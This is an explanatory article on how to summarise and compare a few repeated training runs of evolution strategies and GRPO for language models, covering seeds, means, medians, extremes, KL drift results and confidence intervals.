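# Comparing evolutionary and reinforcement-learning methods over a few repeated runs: what means, medians, minima and maxima can show

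## Why do repeated runs of the same learning method give different results?

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning are two families of methods for improving a computer program through trial and scoring. An evolutionary algorithm makes varied copies of a candidate solution, scores them, and builds the next candidate from the copies that scored well. A reinforcement-learning program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that led to higher rewards. Engineers use evolutionary algorithms to design antennas and plan factory schedules, and reinforcement learning to control robots and play video games. Since 2025, researchers have also compared the two methods for further training large language models that have already learned from a large amount of text.

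Evolutionary and reinforcement-learning methods both use random numbers, so training the same method twice on the same task produces two different programs with different scores. A run is one complete, independent training or search. The seed is the number that starts the software's random number generator, and "three seeds" in a paper usually means three runs. A study that compares two methods is therefore comparing small samples of the scores each method could produce.

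### How ES and GRPO learn

Evolution strategies (ES) search by altering the model itself. In the version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied to language models, each iteration begins with the current parameters θ, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. The program adds random noise to all of them, thirty separate times, which gives thirty slightly different models. Each one answers training questions and earns a reward. The program then standardises the thirty rewards (it subtracts their average and divides by their spread), so that a copy with an above-average reward gets a positive score Z and a below-average copy a negative one. The new parameters are

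θ′ = θ + (α/30) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z₃₀ε₃₀)

where ε₁ is the noise in the first copy and α sets the step size. Noise that helped pulls the model towards itself; noise that hurt pushes it away. Then the cycle starts again, for some hundreds of iterations.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) varies the answers instead. The model answers one question several times, choosing each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its probabilities. If it gives eight answers, two of them right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the rewards have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each right answer then gets a standardised score, called its advantage, of about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. The program next computes how every parameter affects the probability of every token, which ES does not do, and adjusts the parameters slightly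 to make the better answers more likely. A cap limits how far one update can go. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

A third approach, LLM evolutionary search, uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite computer programs. An evaluator scores the programs, and the search keeps the best ones without training any model.

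### Where chance enters

In ES, randomness enters mainly through the noise added to the model's parameters. Qiu and colleagues had each perturbed copy always choose the most probable token, so any difference in reward between two copies comes from their parameters. In GRPO, the model makes a random choice at every token of every answer. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that this is why reinforcement learning varied more between their runs than ES did.

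A seed controls more than the random answers. *WinDOM* (2026) trained small models to find elements on a computer screen. In its GRPO runs, the seed determined which 8,000 training prompts were used, their order, and the sampling of answers. All three runs started from byte-identical models. When researchers train only a small add-on to the model (a LoRA adapter), the seed may also set the add-on's starting weights, as it did in *DAGent* (2026). Classic reinforcement learning often trains a neural network from scratch, with all its starting weights chosen at random.

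Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, liken the starting weights to nature and the stream of experience to nurture. A reinforcement-learning program generates its own training data by acting on what it has learned so far, so an early chance difference changes the data it learns from later. Two GRPO runs in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) already differed at the start, when 184 of the 256 items in the batch carried a learning signal under one seed and 112 under the other.

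Removing one source of chance seems to leave most of the variation between runs in place. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained sets of five small language models from scratch and measured how much their final error varied. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order were random, 0.0076 when only the starting weights were random, and 0.0072 when only the data order was random. Five models give a rough estimate of spread, but the three figures are close enough to suggest that either source alone produces nearly all of the variation.

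Then there is the hardware. Computers round after each addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends very slightly on the order of adding, and a graphics processor may change that order from one execution to the next. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) lists this among the things a seed leaves open, along with the order in which parallel loading processes deliver the data. How much it matters varies enormously:

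- *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) trained a portfolio-trading program with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. Repeats with one seed on one device ended anywhere from −83.1% to +306.7% in excess return on test data. That is 70% of the range that a hundred different seeds covered.
- In *The FID Lottery* (2026), 24 trainings of an image generator at one seed differed by less than the noise in the quality score itself.
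- *GzDRL* (2026) describes a robot simulator in which five runs at one seed matched in every parameter, while five runs at different seeds had a standard deviation of 7% of their mean.

A rounding difference could compound over the trading program's 1,200 episodes, which probably explains some of the contrast. A seed and a run are therefore different things, which matters when counting runs. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) also make this distinction in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*.

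### The run distribution and its summaries

If one method were trained an unlimited number of times with the same task, settings, data and kind of machine, its scores would form a spread called the run distribution. Three or five actual runs are a sample from this distribution, and their mean estimates its true mean, which nobody can observe. Patterson and colleagues compare a learning algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each trained program to one animal. A biologist would test more than one rat to find out how well the subspecies learns mazes.

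*RLDISCOVER* (2026) shows how far an estimate from a few runs can be from the true value. In its MountainCar task, a program must get an underpowered car up a hill. A run either succeeds and scores around −130, or fails and scores exactly −200. One training program averaged −178.6 over three runs, because two of them failed. Over ten runs, the same training program succeeded eight times and averaged −144.9. If the true success rate is eight in ten, three runs will include exactly two failures about one time in ten, so the first result was unlucky but not extraordinary.

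To illustrate the usual summaries, suppose five runs of a method scored 60, 66, 68, 76 and 80, where higher scores are better.

| Summary | Value | What it estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean (the sum divided by five) | 70 | The average score over unlimited runs |
| Median (the middle score in order) | 68 | The score that half of all runs would exceed |
| Minimum | 60 | The worst score to expect among five runs |
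| Maximum | 80 | The best score to expect among five runs |
| Standard deviation (SD) | 8 | The typical distance of a single run from the mean |

The distances from the mean are −10, −4, −2, +6 and +10, and their squares add up to 256. Dividing by four, one less than the number of runs, and taking the square root gives an SD of 8. Dividing by five would understate the spread, because the scores always lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one. The SD measures how much single runs vary. The uncertainty of the mean is smaller and shrinks as more runs are added. When lower scores are better, as with errors, the minimum is the best run and the maximum is the worst.

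### What counts as a repeat

A training run gives one result for the method, however many numbers it produces along the way. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compares ES and GRPO. Its longer ES setting used thirty perturbed copies in each of 300 iterations, or 9,000 scored models. These count as one run because each group of thirty shared the same centre and all 9,000 fed into one final model.

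Test questions are a subtler case. On a chemistry task with 2,000 test questions, Hoy and colleagues report an accuracy of 74.9% for GRPO. Call it 75%. The sampling error of such a figure is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0097

or about 1 percentage point. If one tested this same model on another 2,000 questions of the same kind, its accuracy would typically move by about a point. A second training run is another matter. It would produce a different model, which might score 74% or 68%, and the first model's 2,000 answers hold no information about which. A test with 200,000 questions would cut the sampling error to a tenth of a point and leave that ignorance exactly where it was.

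*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) separates variation between tests from variation between runs. It studies agent evolution, a form of search that improves an AI agent's prompts, stored skills or memory without changing its model. Let σ be the standard deviation (SD) of the score when the same finished product is tested repeatedly, and τ the SD of true quality between products of different runs. The variance of the score from one run with one test is then σ² + τ². If σ is 1 point and τ is 3, a single score has an SD of √10, or about 3.2 points. Averaging many tests of the same product can bring that SD close to 3, but reducing it further requires averaging over more runs. Across the paper's experiments, τ ranged from 0 to 12.3 points, and σ was as high as 4.5.

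*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) adds the choice of test material as a separate source of variation. In its maze-like tasks, repeating the evaluation reduces evaluation noise and using more seeds reduces the variation between runs, but only testing on more maps supports a claim about maps outside the test set.

Published wording can make it unclear whether scores vary because of training or testing. *EvoSkill-S1* (2026) reports an SD over "eight independent evaluation runs" and states that nothing was retrained between them, so the SD measures only variation in testing. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) evaluated three trained models three times each, which gives nine scores but only three training runs. Such designs are used mostly to save money. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) explains that many test episodes are cheap compared with retraining, so most of its results rest on a single model.

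Some repeats rerun only part of the training. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) trained its warm-up stage once, then ran reinforcement learning from it three times. Those three runs show how the last stage varies given that warm-up, but if the warm-up happened to turn out well, all three benefit. Comparisons of ES and GRPO are also partial repeats, since every run begins with the same pretrained model. This is reasonable for the question they address, but the "fixed conditions" of the run distribution then include that particular model.

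### Why seed 42 does not match two runs

Hoy and colleagues list seeds 42, 52 and 62 for both methods, but the ES and GRPO runs at seed 42 are not a matched pair, as two eyes of one patient might be in a medical trial, so their results should not be subtracted as if they were. The seed only sets where a random number generator starts. ES turns the resulting numbers into noise on billions of parameters, while GRPO uses them to pick tokens, so there is no reason to expect a seed that helps one method to help the other.

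Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, shows that running two methods on the same seeds reduces the variance of their average difference only when their scores have positive covariance, meaning that they tend to rise and fall together from seed to seed. With n pairs, this variance equals the variance for independent runs minus (2/n) times the covariance, so pairing has no effect when the covariance is zero and increases the variance when it is negative. In Sharma's simulated economy, where tax policies were learned with and without a basic income, the correlation between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, and pairing greatly reduced the uncertainty.

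Using the same seeds for two methods may not make their results vary together, even when the methods are closely related. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) trained its method and a reinforcement-learning baseline, DAPO, with seeds 42, 43 and 44, which controlled data order and sampled answers in both. The gains over DAPO were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, with an SD of 0.61. The two methods had separate SDs of 0.34 and 0.32, so if their runs were independent, the gains would have an SD of about 0.47. The paired runs therefore agreed less than independent runs would, if anything, although three pairs are far too few to estimate a correlation, and the gain is large compared with either SD. To pair runs more closely, an experimenter can give a shared source of randomness, such as the order of the questions, its own generator and use the same seed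 for it in both methods. Otherwise, it is safer to treat the runs as independent.

### Which score a run gets

Each run produces a series of scores, and researchers have to choose one number to represent it. They should choose how to do this before seeing the results, because the choice can change which run looks better. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, the first of two GRPO runs peaked at 55.3% accuracy at step 150 and finished at 52.0%, while the second reached its maximum of 53.6% at the last step. The first run therefore looks better if runs are compared by peak score, but the second looks better if they are compared by final score.

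Researchers can reasonably report the score of the final checkpoint (the saved model at the end of training), an average over the training curve, or the score of the checkpoint that did best on separate validation data. An average suits questions about how fast a method learns. Reporting the peak score on the test data is a problem because it selects lucky moments and so tends to overstate performance. Comparing methods scored by different rules is worse. Agarwal and colleagues scored one game-playing method, DER, by the maximum-based rule behind the published results of a rival, CURL. DER's score rose far above CURL's reported one, although the published figures had put CURL ahead. *MLToolBench* (2026) followed a cleaner practice, evaluating the final checkpoint of every run and choosing neither seed nor checkpoint by test performance.

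### How many runs are usual

The usual number of runs differs sharply between fields. In deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks, Agarwal and colleagues found that 3 to 10 runs were common. The main reason is computing time, since five runs on each of about fifty Atari games took more than 1,000 days of GPU time. Recent figures are in or near that range. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) describes 5 to 20 runs as standard, and the benchmark *CRAX* (2026) reports ten.

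Evolutionary computation developed on test problems that a computer can score quickly, and its researchers tend to do more runs. Gjorgjieva, Tuba and Eftimov (2026), in *Learning to Assess the Reliability of Number-of-Runs Estimation in Stochastic Optimization*, give 15, 25, 30 and 50 as typical fixed numbers of runs. Jakob (2021), in *Applying Evolutionary Algorithms Successfully*, recommends at least 30 where the application allows, preferably 50, and advises against fewer than ten. The number used in practice varies. Doerr, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler*, did eleven runs per algorithm and problem. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026), where scoring one molecule takes many minutes, used 20, and *Threshold-Based Selection for Continuous Optimization* (2026) used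 30.

Researchers working on LLM evolutionary search have not generally adopted evolutionary computation's practice of running a method many times. According to *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), they usually run a method once, and sometimes up to three times. Zeng and colleagues checked 171 results in nine papers on agent evolution and found six that averaged over more than one run. Exceptions include the ten searches per configuration in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) and the 30 independent chains per prompt in *Mutation Without Variation* (2026).

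Most 2026 papers that repeat GRPO training of a language model use three runs. Qiu and colleagues used four runs per setting in their experiment on concise answers, and Hoy and colleagues used three seeds. Whether three runs are enough depends on how much their results vary, but researchers usually use three regardless. Three GRPO runs in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) had average scores of 50.22, 50.16 and 49.50 across a set of mathematics tests. Three GRPO runs in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) had a standard deviation of 12 points on one of the paper's measures.

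## How can the mean, median, minimum and maximum favour different methods?

Hoy and colleagues trained a language model three times with ES and three times with GRPO. On one of their measurements of how much training changed the model, the mean for GRPO was about 15 times the mean for ES, but the median for ES was about 2.5 times the median for GRPO.

### What the study measured

Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, on four tasks in sequence: Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), mathematics problems, multiple-choice chemistry questions, and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). After each stage, Hoy and colleagues used test questions from all four tasks to compare the model with the version from just before that stage. This gives 16 combinations of training stage and test task for each method, 12 of which test a task other than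 the one just trained.

The measure is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token before and after training. If q is a token's probability before and p its probability after, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible tokens. Suppose only two words are possible. A model that moves from 50:50 to 90:10 has a divergence of

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

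in units called nats. Hoy and colleagues call their version incremental because it covers one stage at a time. They also turned off the penalty that GRPO can use to hold KL divergence down, so neither method had a brake on it.

Drift is change in a model on tasks other than the one it is learning. It may mean the model is losing abilities it had, so this section treats low drift as good. However, drift is only a warning sign. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), another comparison with GRPO, found that ES generally preserved performance on tasks outside the training even though it moved the parameters a long way.

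### Recovering the three runs

The study's main figure shows the mean of three runs for each combination, and an appendix adds the median, minimum and maximum. With three runs, those last three numbers are the whole dataset: the minimum is one run, the median is another and the maximum is the third. These are the results on chemistry questions after the chemistry stage, in nats:

| Method | Lowest run | Middle run | Highest run | Mean |
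| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ES | 0.106 | 1.100 | 3.062 | 1.42 |
| GRPO | 0.072 | 0.117 | 3.738 | 1.31 |

The means here are calculated from the three runs, and they match the 1.42 and 1.31 that Hoy and colleagues give in their text.

This works exactly only for three runs. Hozo, Djulbegovic and Hozo (2005), in *Estimating the mean and variance from the median...*, show what can be inferred from the same numbers for larger samples, to help medical reviewers pool trials that report only a median and a range. With five runs, one unknown score lies between the minimum and the median, and another between the median and the maximum. Setting both to their lowest possible values, and then to their highest, gives limits for the mean. The five example scores in the previous section had a minimum of 60, a median of 68 and a maximum of 80, so their mean had to be between 67.2 and 71.2 (it was 70).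 As the sample grows, the limits widen, and the gap between them approaches half the difference between the minimum and the maximum.

The more common format, a mean with an SD, preserves less information. The three ES runs in the table have a mean of 1.42 and an SD of 1.50. Runs of 0.56, 0.56 and 3.15 would have the same mean and SD, but a median only half that of the ES runs.

In the chemistry results, GRPO's mean is only 8% lower than ES's. Its median is about a ninth of ES's, and its minimum is also lower, but its maximum is higher. The means are close by coincidence. The ES runs are spread between 0.1 and 3.1, while two GRPO runs barely moved and one moved further than any ES run. If that run had reached 4.08 instead of 3.74, GRPO would have had the higher mean.

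The ninefold gap between medians is also less impressive than it sounds. Comparing each of the three ES runs with each of the three GRPO runs gives nine pairs, and ES drifted more in five of them, which is about as close to an even split as possible.

### One run reverses the result on BoolQ

After the same chemistry stage, the results on BoolQ questions were:

| Statistic | ES | GRPO | Which drifted more |
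| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 0.086 | 0.028 | ES, 3 times |
| Median | 0.096 | 0.038 | ES, 2.5 times |
| Maximum | 0.127 | 4.431 | GRPO, 35 times |
| Mean | 0.103 | 1.499 | GRPO, 15 times |

A single GRPO run accounts for more than 98% of GRPO's total. Without it, GRPO's mean would be 0.033, about a third of the ES mean. With the other five runs unchanged, any score above 0.243 in that run would still have given GRPO the higher mean. GRPO's median would have been 0.038 for any score of 0.04 or higher in that run.

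The four summaries sometimes agree. On chemistry questions after the mathematics stage, the mean KL divergence was 0.62 for ES and 0.01 for GRPO, and the median, minimum and maximum were also higher for ES. Because KL divergence cannot be negative and the GRPO mean rounds to 0.01, even the highest of the three GRPO runs cannot have exceeded 0.045.

### An accident or a tendency?

Hoy and colleagues point out that GRPO drifted more than ES on a task it was not being trained on in only one case, BoolQ after training on chemistry, and that this exception disappears if one compares medians. The arithmetic is right, but the median removes the exception by ignoring how far the extreme run went. Whether one should ignore that depends on why it happened. It may have been a rare accident, or it may be something GRPO does regularly on this task, in which case any description of the method should include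 it.

Three runs are too few to show how often GRPO makes such a jump. A set of three would contain exactly one run with a jump 14% of the time if 5% of all GRPO runs made one, 44% if a third did, and 19% if 70% did, so the result would be unsurprising at any of these rates. The 95% confidence interval for the rate extends from about 1% to 91%. The procedure used to build such an interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. If the true rate were one in three, the median of three runs would come from a run without a jump in 74% of studies.

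There are a few hints that GRPO's large jump was more than an accident. Hoy and colleagues also trained a second model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, once with each method, and GRPO again made a large jump at the chemistry stage. This is only weak evidence because it comes from one run on a different model. ES can also produce large changes on chemistry questions, as one run reached 3.062. However, the GRPO data also include a jump of this size on BoolQ, where no ES run exceeded 0.127.

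A fourth run can change how two methods compare. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Countdown with plain GRPO and with GRPO on a fixed schedule from easy to hard problems, using four seeds for each. The scores are accuracies, so higher is better.

| | Plain GRPO | Fixed schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed 42 | 43.2% | 44.5% |
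| Seed 43 | 47.0% | 41.9% |
| Seed 44 | 7.7% | 19.2% |
| Seed 1 | 7.7% | 34.3% |
| Median, first three | 43.2% | 41.9% |
| Median, all four | 25.5% | 38.1% |
| Mean, first three | 32.6% | 35.2% |
| Mean, all four | 26.4% | 35.0% |

After the first three seeds, a reader could reasonably have called the 7.7% an outlier, and plain GRPO would have been slightly ahead on the median. With the fourth seed included, it is almost 13 points behind. Pant and colleagues state that the two scores of 7.7%, which look like a copying mistake, come from separate runs with separately saved models. They describe plain GRPO's results as falling into two clusters, and no run scored near the mean of 26.4%.

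This shows that a GRPO training setup can fail in half of its runs and still look, after three runs, like a good method with one unlucky result. We cannot conclude from this that the GRPO run in the chemistry experiment was also a regular failure, because the task, the model and the kind of extreme result are all different.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also interprets three runs. Two runs of a 35-billion-parameter model scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7, which the paper treats as an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation around an average. Its best evidence is that the low run did worse on both logic and instruction following, while the language and length of the model's reasoning hardly varied between runs. This makes it more plausible that the model learned something different in that run. The paper's estimate that about one run in three fails this way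 is much weaker, because it is based on one failure.

Dropping the extreme run would be worse than using the median, because readers would no longer know that the run had happened. Patterson and colleagues note that researchers who test rats in mazes often exclude animals that perform badly, and can justify this because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement-learning researchers seldom know of a comparable cause for a bad run, so Patterson and colleagues advise caution. A documented fault, such as a crashed machine or a corrupted file, would be a good reason to exclude a run, but a surprising score alone would not.

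### Which statistic suits which decision

The four statistics measure different things, so which one matters depends on how someone would use the result. To illustrate this, we can assume for now that the BoolQ results describe the two methods exactly.

An organisation that plans to train hundreds of models and cares about the total drift should compare means, because the mean times the number of runs gives the total, and it would choose ES. This choice assumes that harm grows in proportion to KL divergence, so that one run at 4.4 nats is as bad as 44 runs at 0.1. That may well be false, because small drifts might do no harm, and beyond some point further drift might do no more harm.

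The median is more useful to someone who will train a single model and wants the method that will probably drift less. It favours GRPO, which drifted less than ES in six of the nine possible pairs of runs. The maximum, which favours ES, is more relevant if the model will be used without further checks and a badly altered model would cause serious problems.

The minimum matters to a team that can train three models, measure the drift of each and keep the least altered one. This is realistic, since anyone who still has the earlier model can measure KL divergence before releasing the new one. The minimum favours GRPO, at 0.028 against 0.086 for the evolutionary method. A team that saw 4.431 would train again. Even if one GRPO run in three drifted that far, it would take only 1.5 runs on average to get one that didn't, so the extreme run might mean extra training more than danger.

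Three runs do not describe either method exactly. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) warns that the best and worst values each depend on a single run, and considers the median more robust if there are enough data points. With three runs, the median is also a single run's score. A fourth GRPO run that scored about 4.4 would raise GRPO's BoolQ median from 0.038 to about 2.2, far above that of ES.

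### Why every run should be in the table

With three runs per method, a paper can print all the scores instead of choosing between summaries. Small samples are also common in biology. *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs* (Weissgerber, Milic and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 703 physiology articles, in which the smallest group in a figure typically had four observations. About 86% of the articles used bar graphs, and only 13% plotted each observation as a point. The paper shows four datasets that produce almost the same bar graph. In the first, two groups differ slightly throughout. In the second, the apparent difference comes from one outlier. The third seems to have two clusters, and in the fourth, one group has too few observations to judge. It recommends showing the full data whenever the sample is small.

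Missing data can also distort later work. In an example from Hozo and colleagues, reviewers of an anaemia drug could pool only two trials of one group of patients, partly because other researchers had reported medians instead of means. The pooled estimate was that the drug raised haemoglobin by 2.05 grams per decilitre. When Hozo and colleagues estimated the missing figures and added two more trials, the estimate fell to 1.22.

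Some papers on reinforcement learning report the result of every run. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times to give accurate answers and measured how much its behaviour depended on its stated reasoning. The effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant against that run's control tests, but one was negative. The mean alone, +0.029, would suggest a small positive effect and hide the negative result.

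A full table can also show that a disagreement between these statistics means very little. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant called Cue-GRPO on competition mathematics. With one attempt per problem, the variant solved 8.3%, 8.6% and 8.2% of problems in its three runs, and GRPO solved 8.4%, 7.6% and 8.7%. The mean and minimum favour Cue-GRPO, while the median and maximum favour GRPO. No run is extreme, but the two methods are so close that small differences decide each ranking, and choosing which statistic to report could make either method look better. With 256 attempts per problem, the variant leads on all four statistics and on every seed, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. The table also shows that seed 42, used for the paper's main experiment, was the variant's most favourable seed on both measures.

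The appendix of Hoy and colleagues comes close to this standard, and without it readers could not trace the BoolQ reversal to one run. But the scores are sorted, so readers can't tell which ones came from the same run. The GRPO run that moved by 3.738 on chemistry questions was probably the same one that moved by 4.431 on BoolQ, since both numbers describe the same training stage. In that case there was one unusual event, perhaps a run that changed its whole style of answering. If they were different runs, two of the three GRPO runs were unusual, and it becomes much harder to call the result an accident. Labelling each score with its seed would settle the matter without taking more space, because a median, minimum and maximum for 16 combinations and two methods make 96 numbers, and so do the scores of the three runs.

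## Is the mean or the median the better summary of a few runs?

To show which method did better, most studies report one number per method, usually the mean or the median of its runs. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes such a comparison as an attempt to rank two true means or two true medians from a sample of runs. The true means and the true medians can rank the same two methods in opposite orders, and more runs will not resolve that disagreement.

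### What each one estimates

The mean estimates the average score over many runs, and the median estimates the score that half of all runs would exceed. These two values are equal when the distribution of scores is symmetric, as in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. They usually differ when the distribution is skewed (one tail is longer than the other) or has two peaks of unequal size.

Suppose method A scores 100 in 80% of its runs and 0 in the rest, while method B always scores 85. A's true mean is 0.8 × 100 = 80, which is lower than B's, but its true median is 100, which is higher. Over many runs, B produces a higher total even though A beats it in 80% of them.

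A study with five runs of each method could easily get the order of the means wrong. There is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five runs of A succeed, which gives A a mean of 100 and puts it ahead of B on both mean and median. A single failure lowers A's mean to 80, which is below B's. The order of the medians is much less likely to be wrong, because at least three of A's five runs would have to fail, and the chance of that is 6%.

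Doubling the number of runs doesn't help here. With ten runs, A still has a mean of 90 after one failure, and the chance of at most one failure is 38%. Even with a hundred runs, A would wrongly have the higher mean about 8% of the time.

The choice between mean and median matters only when runs vary a lot. In any distribution, the mean and median are at most one standard deviation (SD) apart, so if the true means of two methods differ by more than the sum of their SDs, the medians must rank the methods in the same order. In the example, the means differ by only 5 points and A has an SD of 40, so the medians need not agree with the means on which method is better.

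Real run distributions can look like A's. Patterson and colleagues tested DQN, a reinforcement-learning method in which a neural network estimates how much reward each action will bring, on a navigation task called PuddleWorld. About 5% of its runs scored very badly. A sample of ten runs will include none of these about 60% of the time, and will then overstate the average performance and understate the variation. Patterson and colleagues needed about 30 runs to estimate the mean accurately. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found a similar tail of bad runs when DQN learned to land a simulated spacecraft. It warns that a study with three seeds would most likely report the mean of the good runs and miss DQN's instability. When failures are rare, the mean of three runs, like the median, usually describes only the successful runs, although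 readers may assume that the mean accounts for failures.

Scores can also be skewed the other way. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN 1,000 times on the task with the underpowered car. The mean score was about −425, but most runs scored around −450 and a minority around −250. A single run would probably score slightly worse than the mean.

In *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties*, most searches found moderately good molecules and a few found exceptional ones. The paper reports medians so that one lucky search cannot raise a method's reported result. The median suits a chemist who will run a single search, but not a chemist who will run twenty and make the best molecule found.

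### How precise each one is

If several laboratories each ran the same method five times, their means and medians would vary from one laboratory to another. The more precise summary is the one that varies less. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, simulated ten million samples of normal data at each sample size up to 100. They measured the median's efficiency, which is the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the median. It was 0.74 for three values, 0.70 for five and 0.72 for ten, and it approaches 0.64 as samples grow. It rises slightly at ten because the median of an even number of values is the average of the middle two. With normal data, the median of five runs is therefore only as precise as the mean of 3.5 runs, which matters when each run takes days on expensive hardware.

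The order can reverse when the distribution has heavy tails, meaning that extreme scores are much more common than in normal data. Every extreme score moves the mean, but it hardly affects the median. *Quantile processes and their applications in finite populations* (2024) gives a condition for large samples from a population whose mean and median are equal. The median is more precise than the mean if

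σ² > 1 / (4f²)

where σ² is the variance of single scores and f is the height of the distribution's curve at the median. For normal data, the right-hand side equals 1.57σ², so the mean is more precise, and 1/1.57 is the limiting efficiency of 0.64. An example with heavy tails is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped. Its variance is 3 and the right-hand side is 1.85, so the median is about 1.6 times as efficient as the mean.

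The median is a poor choice when a distribution has two peaks of similar size. Few runs then score near the middle, so f in the formula is small and the median is imprecise. Suppose a method scores 100 in 60% of runs and 0 in the others. The median of five runs will be 0 in 32% of studies and 100 in the other 68%, so its SD is 47 points, compared with 22 for the mean. Similarly, in the GRPO runs that Pant and colleagues described as two clusters, the fourth seed moved the median by almost 18 points and the mean by about 6.

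Imprecision can also bias a choice between methods. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of programs that play Atari games, points out that researchers who keep the model with the highest mean over a few seeds tend to favour models whose scores vary a lot. Such models are more likely to get a high mean by luck.

The usual argument for the median is that it resists outliers. Park and colleagues calculate how many values in a sample can be arbitrarily wrong before a summary can be arbitrarily wrong too. The median can tolerate one bad value out of three, two out of five and four out of ten, while the mean can tolerate none. Park and colleagues were concerned with corrupted data, such as faulty measurements in a factory, whereas a failed training run is a real result of the method. Patterson and colleagues saw some DQN programs learn to jump off a cliff at the start of every attempt. They object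 to the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, because leaving out such runs ignores the method's shortcomings. The objection applies equally to the median.

The median also doesn't make up for having too few runs. *Stochastic Algorithms Assessment Using Performance Profiles* (Costa, Espírito Santo and Oliveira, 2011) compares a genetic algorithm, a type of evolutionary algorithm, with simulated annealing, a random search that gradually stops accepting changes for the worse. It uses medians because the results were not symmetric. After ten runs on each of 40 problems, the genetic algorithm had the best median on 60% of the problems and seemed clearly ahead, but after 80 or 100 runs, each method was best on about half.

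### A confidence interval for the mean

The standard 95% confidence interval for a mean is

mean ± t × s/√n

where s is the SD of the runs and n is the number of runs. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution. With very many runs it is 1.96, but it is larger in small samples because s is itself only an estimate. It is 4.303 for three runs, 2.776 for five and 2.262 for ten. After division by √n, the interval extends 2.48 SDs either side of the mean for three runs, 1.24 for five and 0.72 for ten. Adding two runs to a study of three therefore halves the interval, if the SD stays the same. The formula even works for two runs, but the interval then extends 9 SDs each way.

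The five example scores from the first section (60, 66, 68, 76 and 80) have a mean of 70 and an SD of 8, so the interval is 70 ± 9.9, or 60.1 to 79.9.

This calculation assumes that the run distribution is close to normal, which three or five runs are too few to check. The assumption fails for method A. If all five runs succeed, their SD is zero and the interval shrinks to 100, although the true mean is 80. Over all possible sets of five runs, the 95% interval contains A's true mean only 67% of the time. A strongly skewed sample can also give an interval that includes impossible values. For the three GRPO runs on BoolQ in the previous section, the interval extends from −4.8 to 7.8 nats, though KL divergence cannot be negative. Patterson and colleagues recommend plotting the scores before using the t-interval. By default they prefer the bootstrap, which resamples the runs but generally needs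 more of them.

### A confidence interval for the median

The median has a simpler interval, with the lowest and highest runs as its ends, that requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Penn State's *19.1*, a lesson in an online statistics course, introduces the idea with a sample of five.

By definition, each run has a probability of ½ of scoring above the true median, provided that scores are continuous, so that ties do not occur. The interval misses the true median only if all n runs land above it or all n land below it. Each of these has a probability of (½)ⁿ, so the interval contains the true median with probability

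1 − 2 × (½)ⁿ = 1 − 2^(1−n)

The range from the lowest to the highest score contains a method's true median with 75% confidence for three runs, 94% for five and 97% for six. No wider interval is possible from the scores alone, so a study with fewer than six runs cannot reach 95% confidence about the median without assuming something about the distribution. With ten runs, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest score still gives 98% confidence.

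For the five example scores, the range from 60 to 80 contains the true median with 94% confidence. This range is almost identical to the t-interval for the mean, but it doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed. When scores can tie, as method A's do, the probability that the range contains the true median is at least as high as the formula gives. The range of five runs of A includes the true median of 100 unless all five fail, which happens in about one in 3,000 studies.

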